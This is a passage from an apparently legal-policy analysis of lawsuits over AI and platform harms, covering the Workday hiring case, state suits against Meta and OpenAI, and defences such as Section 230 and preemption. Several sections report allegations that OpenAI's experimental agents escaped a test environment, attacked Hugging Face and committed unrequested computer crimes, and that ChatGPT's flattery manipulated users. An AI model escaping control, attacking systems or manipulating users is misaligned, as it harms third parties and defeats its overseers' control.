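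Workday is now trying to break up the group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings of 10 November, in which the company also opposed nationwide classes over race, sex, age and disability. Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each decides which features to switch on.

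Workday's best argument is about causation. The claimants report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If older applicants do just as badly without the feature, it may not be the cause. Individual statements cannot settle this. That would take rejection rates by age at both sets of employers, and the data the claimants obtained in discovery does not record age, though they might be able to estimate it from graduation dates. Their expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation, which is a serious gap in an age discrimination case.

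Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group, its members will have to sue individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Few are likely to, because each would face the cost of a federal lawsuit over jobs they might not have got anyway.

### SafeRent and Deliveroo

A similar case over housing has already produced a result. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with good references and a government voucher that would cover most of her rent. The building's managers turned her down because SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, had given her a low score. She and others sued in 2022, arguing that the score put Black and Hispanic renters at a disadvantage by relying on credit history and ignoring housing vouchers. SafeRent said that landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 the judge allowed the main housing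 claims to go ahead.

In November 2024 the judge approved a settlement of about $2.3 million. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing, but it agreed that for five years it would not score applicants who use vouchers unless independent experts had validated the score. Landlords see the underlying records instead. The settlement therefore changed the company's conduct and imposed an enforceable but temporary duty.

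In Italy, trade unions sued the food-delivery company Deliveroo over software it ran itself. Riders booked shifts through an app that gave first choice to those with the best attendance scores, and a late cancellation lowered a rider's score whatever the reason. At the end of 2020 a court in Bologna held that this was indirect discrimination, because riders who joined a strike lost points just like those who failed to turn up, and awarded the unions €50,000.

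The test in EU law is whether a rule *would* put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The judge could see that from how the scoring worked, so the unions did not have to produce selection rates for strikers. Mobley's lawyers would have an easier task under that test, although they would still need to know which factors Workday's software uses.

### Which AI harms discrimination law reaches

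US federal law bans discrimination in employment, housing and credit, so it covers most systems that screen job applicants, tenants or borrowers. Protection is patchier in insurance because states do most of the regulating. A 2021 Colorado law, for example, requires insurers to check whether their algorithms discriminate unfairly by race and other characteristics.

Discrimination law does not cover every bad decision. A hiring tool that rejects good applicants at random breaks no discrimination law, and Robodebt's false debts would have been just as wrong if they had fallen equally on every group. Discrimination law also does not help the families suing over suicides or the nonprofits worried about a catastrophe, because they are not complaining that one group did worse than another.

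It also reaches companies like Workday more easily than the makers of general-purpose models. Suppose a manager pastes 200 CVs into ChatGPT and asks for the best ten. A rejected applicant could still sue the employer, but would struggle to argue that it had delegated hiring to OpenAI, because the manager chose the criteria and OpenAI probably does not know that anyone is hiring. Lin's ruling, by contrast, relied on the allegation that Workday's software did more than mechanically apply the employer's criteria. A large group of claimants would also find it hard to identify a single practice that affected them all, because another manager would word the request differently and get a different ranking.

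A developer that moves into hiring would be more exposed to discrimination claims. In September 2025 OpenAI announced plans for a platform to match workers with employers. A company running such a platform might count as an employment agency, a category that did not fit Workday.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The US government initially supported Mobley. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, filed a brief in favour of the agent theory, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Then in April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows. He argued that the theory pushes employers to balance their workforce by race to avoid lawsuits, and that this is itself discrimination. Supporters of the theory reply that without it, companies could keep using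 tests that exclude people for no good reason. Their reply is especially strong for software, because there may be no intent to prove.

The EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The repeal matters because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private claimants cannot enforce those rules themselves.

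Employment and housing claimants are better protected, since a president cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it under the age discrimination law in 2005 and the housing law in 2015. Private suits like Mobley's can therefore continue, but without a federal agency that can investigate and demand data on the claimants' behalf. Mobley's age claim is also vulnerable because federal appeal courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that only employees, not job applicants, can bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law. Lin has let the claim proceed, but a higher court could disagree.

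Several states have meanwhile strengthened their own rules. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have expressly covered automated hiring systems and required employers to keep the data for four years. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have discriminatory effects. Mills reports that since October a Connecticut law has stopped employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. New York City requires employers to publish audits that compare their hiring tools' selection rates between groups, with fines of up to $1,500 a day. But the state comptroller found in December 2025 that the city was enforcing this poorly.

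Lin's June 2026 ruling could extend the reach of California's law beyond the state. Workday had argued that the law did not protect people who live and seek work elsewhere. Lin disagreed, because the company allegedly directed the screening from its Californian headquarters. If higher courts accept this, an applicant in Texas could use California law against a Californian software supplier, even if federal agencies refuse to act.

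## Lawsuits by state attorneys general and consumer regulators

A state attorney general, the chief legal officer of a US state, often does not have to show that a particular person was hurt, whereas parents who sue over a child's suicide have to connect the chatbot to that death. In August 2026 attorneys general used this advantage to win a settlement of up to $17.1 billion from Meta. At least eleven states have sued OpenAI since June, many with similar claims.

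### What a public enforcer has to prove

Every US state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. In a typical deception case, the state must show that a company said something, or left something out, that was likely to mislead consumers on a point that mattered to them. It usually does not have to show that any customer believed the statement and was harmed as a result.

The state can then ask for a civil penalty for each violation, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. Suppose the maximum is $5,000 per violation and 200,000 teenagers read one false safety claim before signing up. If the claim is the violation, the company could owe up to $5,000. If each reader is a violation, it could owe up to $1 billion. If the court counts only the 75,000 who would not have signed up if they had known the truth, it could owe up to $375 million.

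A second kind of claim uses the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that both states and the federal government enforce. It requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or knows the child's age. Collecting the data without consent breaks the law even if the child is not harmed.

*Public nuisance* is much older. It is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as the use of a road or a river. A government that proves one can get an order to *abate* it, meaning to stop the interference and clean up what it caused. Attorneys general have extended the idea to products. Almost every state sued the tobacco industry in the 1990s, and the settlements cost it hundreds of billions of dollars (Stan 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco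 moment*). Not all judges accept this use of nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million order against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a legal product.

### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 and won on both deception and nuisance. A jury heard the deception claims first. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge told the jurors to count the people under 18 who used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would not have used them if it had. In March 2026 the jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, $375 million in total. Instagram averaged about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in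 the state between 2018 and 2024, so the count equals about two-fifths of that number.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the nuisance claim himself, after a separate trial in May. Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may order the owner to stop the emissions and repair the damage but not to close the factory. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against Meta. He treated the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its output, and psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children as pollution that reached schools, hospitals and the police.

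The state still had to prove causation, but for a population instead of a person. One of its experts estimated that 26% of young New Mexicans with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. Meta's experts answered that studies do not definitively establish such a link. That estimate also covers all social media, and teenagers in the state use YouTube and TikTok more than Meta's apps. Biedscheid weighed the evidence as a whole and held Meta liable because it had contributed substantially to the harm, even if others had too.

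On 6 August Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening. The state had asked for $3.7 billion (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). He cut the sum partly because the state's plan ran for 15 years and would have paid for harms that do not yet exist. Including the jury's penalty, Meta owes $942 million.

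Biedscheid also ordered changes to the apps, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, restrictions on AI chatbots, and warnings. The changes apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, PBS reports. Meta said it would appeal. He refused to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026).

### The multistate settlement

Twenty-nine states jointly sued Meta in 2023, after an investigation that began in 2021. The first trial, for California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, opened in a federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026. *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) groups the claims into three: that Meta lied about risks, that its features induce compulsive use, and that it collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

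Meta settled on 26 August, before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified. It admitted no wrongdoing. The deal covers 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia, but not those of Florida, New Mexico and Texas. It is a *consent judgment*, a settlement that a court enters as its own order and can enforce. Calvert reports that the judge has approved it.

Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years. About $12 billion is guaranteed, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

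- a limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram together;
- no access between midnight and 6 a.m.;
- no notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours;
- no counts of likes on display, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
- the option of a feed that an algorithm has not personalised.

Only a parent can lift the two-hour time limit and the night block. Videos of 22 minutes or longer do not count towards the limit. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies.

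Meta will pay the remaining money, about $5.3 billion, only if its rivals accept similar limits and pay comparable sums. If they do, Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour and its night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Bansal and Hendrix name TikTok, YouTube and Snap as the rivals, while Calvert mentions only TikTok and YouTube's owner, Google. A rival can qualify by settling with the states, by coming under a law with equivalent rules, or by complying voluntarily in a way that someone can verify. Accounts differ on whether Google and TikTok would each owe $5.3 billion or split it.

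Under the clause, Meta pays more if its competitors behave better. A company that limits teenagers' use on its own may lose them to other apps, so Meta has a commercial reason to pay for the same limits elsewhere. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calls this a prisoner's dilemma that Meta is presenting as moral leadership. TikTok has little reason to hurry. It settled a separate case with the US Justice Department in the same week for $400 million, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026).

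AI developers face the same problem when they consider testing their models longer, because a competitor may release first. An attorney general could offer one developer a deal that becomes stricter once the others join. Such a deal might avoid some of the antitrust trouble that a private agreement to slow down has already caused, because each company would be dealing with the state rather than its competitors.

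### Whether $17.1 billion deters

Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). The full settlement is 8.5% of that, but Meta has ten years to pay. At $1.7 billion a year, it costs the company about three days' revenue annually, or about two days' if Meta pays only the guaranteed part. Meta's revenue will probably grow, which would make the share smaller.

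New Mexico, which went to judgment, did much better for its size:

| | Total | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico's judgment | $942 million | about $440 |
| Multistate settlement, full amount | $17.1 billion | about $60 |
| Multistate settlement, guaranteed part | $12 billion | about $42 |

At New Mexico's rate, the settling states would have received about $125 billion. An appeals court could still reduce or cancel New Mexico's award, so the states accepted a smaller, more certain sum.

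Investors seem to have been relieved. Techopedia cites a Reuters report that Meta's shares rose 2.3% after the announcement. Some of the rise may only reflect the end of uncertainty about penalties, which Meta had told the court could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought that figure unlikely, if not impossible.

Rossini (2026), in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, argues that the product changes matter more than the money because they alter what a teenager gets by default. This is reasonable, since a fine of this size would not by itself make compulsive use unprofitable. But Rossini also notes that the daily limit and the night block last only five years unless YouTube and TikTok join, and that settling kept much of the evidence from the public.

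### Objections from both sides

Civil-liberties groups think the settlement controls users too much. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) objects that Meta must estimate the age of every user in the participating states, including adults. A new user who declines gets a teenager's account after two weeks. The settlement caps how often the system may mistake a teenager for an adult, at 10% for those aged 16 and 17 and 3% for younger ones when Meta uses a commercial method. It doesn't cap how often the system may mistake an adult for a teenager, and adults misclassified this way can only appeal.

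EFF also worries about teenagers who want looser limits, because they must link their account to a parent's, and the parent then sees the names of everyone who messages the teenager. States can also enforce the rules on content unsuitable for teenagers. Meta has used one of the categories behind those rules to remove information about abortion medication, and EFF fears that an attorney general could press it to remove more. Calvert notes a related criticism that legislators could not have imposed some of these changes without violating the constitutional protection of free speech.

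Child-safety advocates complain that the settlement does too little to change the apps themselves. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement does not address infinite scroll, the feature that keeps loading new posts. Meta will add pauses and reminders instead. Meetali Jain, who runs Tech Justice Law, said the settlement relies too much on parents and leaves alone the algorithms that keep children on the apps.

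Both groups have a point, and their positions overlap. EFF does not object to time limits or non-personalised feeds as such, and says Meta should offer them to users of every age. Removing infinite scroll for everyone would address King's complaint without age checks. It would also cost Meta far more than removing it only for minors, because adults bring in most of its advertising revenue. That may be why the states did not get it.

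### The state suits against OpenAI

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. Its ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). At that maximum, 100,000 violations would cost OpenAI $1 billion. The state also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. One of the orders it seeks would bar OpenAI from collecting children's data without notice, according to the privacy group EPIC.

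On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued in their own courts. They share lawyers and much of their wording. Bernard and Hendrix describe four main complaints:

1. **Safety claims.** OpenAI told parents and other users that its products were safe, while ChatGPT assisted with violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. The states say its nonprofit status, a pledge to spend more computing power on safety research, and an app rating for ages 12 or 13 and up all gave a false impression.
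2. **Children's data.** The company collected it without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children.
3. **Dependency.** ChatGPT's flattery and its imitation of human feeling were ways of manipulating people into using it more.
4. **Rogue agents.** AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, have committed computer crimes that no user asked for. Iowa has a separate count on how OpenAI tests them.

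Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in the same month, also under consumer-protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

OpenAI replied that it has built protections for younger users that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter safeguards. It also said that states should make policy for the whole industry, not one company (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)).

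These cases resemble the ones against Meta, and Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, sees them as a sign of a new willingness to act quickly against AI developers. The deception claims look the most promising because the states do not need to show why any particular user died, which is the hardest part of the private suits. They must still identify false statements, and a judge may regard "safe" as a vague opinion, especially if OpenAI published the risks elsewhere. The pledge on computing power is easier to test, because the company's records should show whether it kept the pledge.

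The nuisance claims will be harder to prove. New Mexico could compare a decade of health surveys with the spread of social media, but ChatGPT was released only in November 2022, and nobody has comparable evidence of its effect on a whole state's mental health.

Deception law punishes a company for what it says about safety, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. A developer that never pledged anything on safety research would be harder to sue on this ground, however little it spent on that research.

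### California and the runaway agents

California's suit of 16 November 2026 concerns a July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the people affected may never have used ChatGPT. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the site for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

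The state has two legal grounds. One is the Unfair Competition Law, because OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control. The other is public nuisance, on the theory that unsafe testing endangers any computer connected to the internet. A public nuisance claim does not depend on a promise, so a company could not avoid one by making no public assurances.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the state appeared to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann (2026), *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That may be a fair complaint about policy, but it is a weak legal defence, because a California appeal court held in a 2017 lead paint case that a company can be liable for a nuisance to which others also contributed. That ruling binds the San Francisco judge, and Biedscheid relied on it against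 Meta.

A better argument for OpenAI would be that most of the danger has not materialised. Under New Mexico's approach, as set out in Biedscheid's ruling, a court can stop an activity that will very probably become a nuisance, but not one whose dangers are merely possible. If California's judge takes a similar view, the 80 incidents will matter a great deal because they show how often OpenAI lost control, though not how much harm resulted.

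The state does not know the details of most of them. It served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, and says it received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation in this way. Even so, the state could demand documents before it sued, whereas a private claimant normally has to file a case first.

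### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation that began that summer, CBS News reported. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026), it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

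The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law. Even if it did, it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally negotiates an order and seeks penalties if the company later violates that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC found that it had violated a 2012 privacy order. The states, however, can seek penalties straight away.

### From defendant to claimant

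In the HIV cases the state was usually the defendant. The nearest equivalent to an attorney general was South Africa's Competition Commission, which investigated the Hazel Tau complaint.

The people affected had more control over that case than American families have over the state suits, because campaigners started it and signed their own agreements with the companies. Attorneys general decide for themselves whom to sue and when to settle. In California, the legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of the state's share of the money from Meta. Families and school districts were not parties to the deal, but they can still bring their own claims.

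Attorneys general are also politicians, and most are elected. Seven of the eight who sued in October are Republicans, whereas the 42 who sued Meta in 2023 came from both parties. An official with political reasons to sue a company may also have political reasons to drop the case. The TAC faced less of this risk because it did not depend on a government to bring its cases.

Two of the eight states, Arkansas and Idaho, have themselves lost lawsuits over disability care. An attorney general's office normally defends state agencies in court, so people harmed by a state's own software need other lawyers.

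## Legal defences that can end a case before trial

An AI developer facing a US lawsuit has two main ways to win before a jury hears the evidence. It can file a *motion to dismiss*, arguing that the claim fails in law even if every allegation is true. After the two sides have exchanged documents, it can seek *summary judgment*, arguing that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Developers can raise four general defences at these stages: Section 230, free speech, their own terms of service, and preemption. Judges have settled very little about how these defences apply to chatbots.

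### Section 230

Section 230 is the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for content other people supply. To use it, a defendant must show three things:

1. It runs an interactive computer service, such as a website or an app.
2. The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. Somebody else provided that information.

A chatbot developer will have most trouble with the third requirement, that the content came from someone else. In an example from Lawfare, one X user posts a war clip and another asks Grok, the site's chatbot, whether the clip is real. X can argue that the clip came from a user, but Grok's answer is new information. The law also denies protection to a company that helped create the content. As the Daily Journal recounts, the flat-sharing site Roommates.com lost its immunity because it made users state protected characteristics in a drop-down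 menu.

Developers could reply that a model learns from text other people wrote and answers only when a user asks. According to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*, the claimants in the Florida State University shooting case have tried to pre-empt this defence by arguing that ChatGPT reasons and talks with its users, unlike a passive store of other people's information. Their argument is stronger in most cases, because a chatbot usually writes sentences that nobody had written before. The defence would be stronger if the chatbot had only quoted a web page and linked to it. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it does not cover generative AI, although judges do not have to follow them.

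No court had ruled on the question by October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* points out that the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case over a 14-year-old's suicide, did not address Section 230. The closest ruling is in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about scammers' advertisements. Meta's AI tools had allegedly added text and images that the scammers never asked for, and the judge accepted that this material could be Meta's own creation. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call that conclusion unprecedented. But the judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, and the case did not involve a chatbot.

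A company does not lose Section 230 protection merely by using AI. In December 2024 a federal judge held that Section 230 covered X's use of AI to moderate content, in a suit by an artist whose accounts X had suspended (Bloomberg Law's *AI Content Moderation Protected by Platform Shield, Judge Says* (2024)). Section 230 also still defeats claims over third parties' products. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that Google used it against people who said the company had falsely advertised its app store as safe.

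| What the claim was about | Did Section 230 block it? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| X's AI moderation of a user's accounts | Mostly | Federal trial judge |
| Scam apps in Google's store | Yes, but the claimants may try again | Federal trial judge |
| Instagram features that encourage compulsive use | No | Massachusetts's highest court and a Los Angeles trial judge |
| Advertisements that Meta's AI tools partly wrote | Not at the first stage | Federal trial judge |
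| A chatbot's own answers | Undecided | |

The Grok image cases may fill the last row. Miller's *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (2026) describes a suit by three Tennessee teenagers who allege that Grok turned existing photos of them into new sexual images. In a separate proposed class action, Grok's maker, xAI, has asked a San José judge to halt the case while the company tries to move it to Texas (KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*).

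### How the social media judges separated design from content

Social media companies have a much better claim to Section 230 than chatbot developers, because users write the posts, but they have still lost important rulings. In November 2025 Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to end K.G.M.'s case, which later produced the verdict against Meta and YouTube. Meta had argued that endless scrolling merely led K.G.M. to other people's posts. Kuhl answered in *P.F., et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc., et al* (Los Angeles County Superior Court, 2025) that a feature can itself cause harm, and that K.G.M. had testified that this one harmed her. A claim can survive even if the injury would not have happened without the posts.

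Kuhl had also ruled that Section 230 protects some of the platforms' features, so the claimants could not base their case on those. In April 2026 Massachusetts's highest court let the state's suit over Instagram's design go ahead, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*.

Meta also tried to appeal before trial. It told the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, that Section 230 gives immunity from being sued at all, so a trial would itself violate its rights. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), three judges rejected this argument on 10 August, holding that Section 230 is only a defence to liability, which a company can raise again on appeal after a final judgment.

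This ruling could matter a great deal to AI developers in federal courts in California. A developer that loses on Section 230 at the start will normally have to hand over its documents and go to trial before an appeal court considers the issue, unless the trial judge permits an early appeal. Most claimants would then want more to settle than they did before the motion. Meta settled with the states about two weeks after the ruling, though it had plenty of other reasons to do so.

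### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits both censorship and damages for speech. To use it as a defence, a developer must show that a chatbot's output is protected speech and that the claim would penalise the developer for that speech. The developer can rely on its own right to speak or on its users' right to receive information.

In 1988 a Californian appeal court threw out a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had shot himself while listening to Ozzy Osbourne, holding that the songs were protected speech. But in 1975 the state's Supreme Court had upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest offered cash to the first listener to reach its disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him had forced a man off the road and killed him. The families suing OpenAI need judges to see ChatGPT as more like the contest than the songs. ChatGPT wrote to one person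 at a time, often after that person had described their state of mind, which helps the families' argument.

In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive what its chatbots wrote. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Judge Anne Conway let the company assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. The claimants' lawyers went further than this in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), announcing that the outputs "are not protected speech". Conway had left the company free to raise the point again with more evidence. She refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025, and the settlement in January 2026 ruled out a later one.

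Barthold (2026) takes the opposite view in *AI and the First Amendment*, written for the think tank TechFreedom. He argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that protecting it is clearly better than letting the government decide which answers an AI may give. The worry is serious, because a state that could penalise a chatbot's words without any First Amendment limit could penalise what it wrote about abortion or an election. But Barthold's point does not require complete immunity, since judges could treat the output as speech and still allow claims like the one against the radio station.

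An August 2026 ruling points the other way, although it concerns social media. A judge in San José refused to block a Californian law on addictive feeds for minors, reasoning that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) strongly criticises the decision because the ruling protects a platform's choice to block a post but not its choice to recommend one. If other judges adopt the mirror argument, it could help claimants complaining of sycophancy, since a chatbot that agrees with everything also reflects its user.

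The speech defence can also undermine a defence under Section 230, which protects companies only from liability for other people's content. In 2024 a federal appeal court in Philadelphia held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations because they were TikTok's own expression. The case concerned a ten-year-old who died copying a video the app had recommended to her. A court could likewise deny Section 230 protection to a developer that calls its chatbot's replies its own speech. The developer can avoid this by relying on its users' speech rights instead, as Character Technologies did.

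OpenAI is using a free-speech defence in the Florida State University shooting case, and the widow of one victim has asked the judge to reject it (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

### Arbitration and class-action waivers

People who sign up for a chatbot accept the company's terms. OpenAI's 2024 terms for US users sent most disputes to *arbitration*, a private hearing before a paid decision-maker instead of a judge, and barred users from joining a class action. Users could opt out within 30 days of opening an account. To enforce such a clause, the company must show that the user agreed to it and that it covers the dispute. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrides state rules against class-action waivers.

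A class-action waiver matters most when each loss is small, because hardly anyone would bring a case alone over a $20 monthly subscription. Lawyers have got round this by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate separately with more than 5,000 couriers, with fees of about $9.5 million.

Arbitration is bad for strategic litigation even if the claimant wins, because the hearing is private and sets no precedent, and the company's documents usually stay secret. But many claimants in the main AI cases never accepted the terms, which limits the threat. Attorneys general are not bound by their residents' contracts, and shooting victims are not bound by the shooter's. California also lets minors cancel most of their contracts. Its courts generally hold that a dead person's arbitration agreement does not bind relatives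 who sue over their own loss. The agreement can still bind claims the dead person would have had, so a family that brings both kinds may have to split its case between court and arbitration.

Companies also risk bad publicity when they invoke arbitration clauses. In 2024 Disney tried to force a widower's wrongful-death suit into arbitration because he had once taken out a trial subscription to its streaming service. It dropped the attempt within weeks, after widespread ridicule.

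### Misuse and disclaimers

OpenAI also relies on its terms to argue that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT. That defence rarely ends a case early, because a jury normally decides whether the company could have foreseen the misuse. But a user's own carelessness can reduce the damages. If a jury put the loss at $10 million and the user's share of the blame at 30%, the company would pay $7 million.

Warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes have helped OpenAI win one case. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued for defamation. A Georgia judge granted OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025, partly because the warnings meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. The journalist had quickly discovered that it was untrue. Such warnings are a much weaker defence against a claim that a chatbot encouraged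 someone to die.

### Preemption and the December 2025 order

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, could defeat more of the claims against developers than the other defences, because nearly all those claims rest on state law. The defendant must point to a federal law that expressly overrides the state law, leaves no room for it, or conflicts with it. The court has already dismissed several claims in the UnitedHealth suit because Medicare law preempted them, but Congress has passed no comparable law on AI safety.

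On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. The order cannot repeal a state's law, so the task force still has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. The order also does not remove ordinary negligence and product liability claims, which come mostly from judges' decisions rather than AI laws.

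In August 2026 the department filed in support of the developer xAI, which was challenging a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools that make fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The judge was then considering whether to suspend the ban. A federal proposal in July had singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

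Although the department is protecting the industry in some ways, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reported in November that a new group would coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI.

### The bills in Congress

Congress could give developers the preemption defence they now lack, and several 2026 proposals would do so in part. A bipartisan House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. In return, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A parent's negligence claim would probably survive, since negligence law does not target AI. California's nuisance suit over OpenAI's runaway agents also relies on a general law,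 but it would be a harder case because it attacks how the company tests models.

The Senate talks of September 2026 went further, both in regulating developers and in limiting state law. The Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a *duty of care* that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the government would also be able to block the release of unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as AI help with nuclear or biological weapons.

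A federal duty that only the government can enforce, combined with a ban on state enforcement, could leave claimants with fewer legal options than they have now. The terms Rozen reported did not include a right for injured people to sue. The negotiators had published no text by 14 September, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a dispute over who would run the safety tests.

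Politicians disagree about the bargain itself. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state law if the federal standard is too weak. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces the states' rules. Trump called the alarm over AI a "hoax" and said he already had enough power over the companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

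In October a House Democrat released a draft proposal meant to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

### Who can loosen the protection

Patents, backed by the TRIPS agreement, protected the drug companies. Governments could still weaken this protection on their own, as South Africa did by allowing parallel imports, India by limiting patents and Brazil by issuing a compulsory licence for efavirenz.

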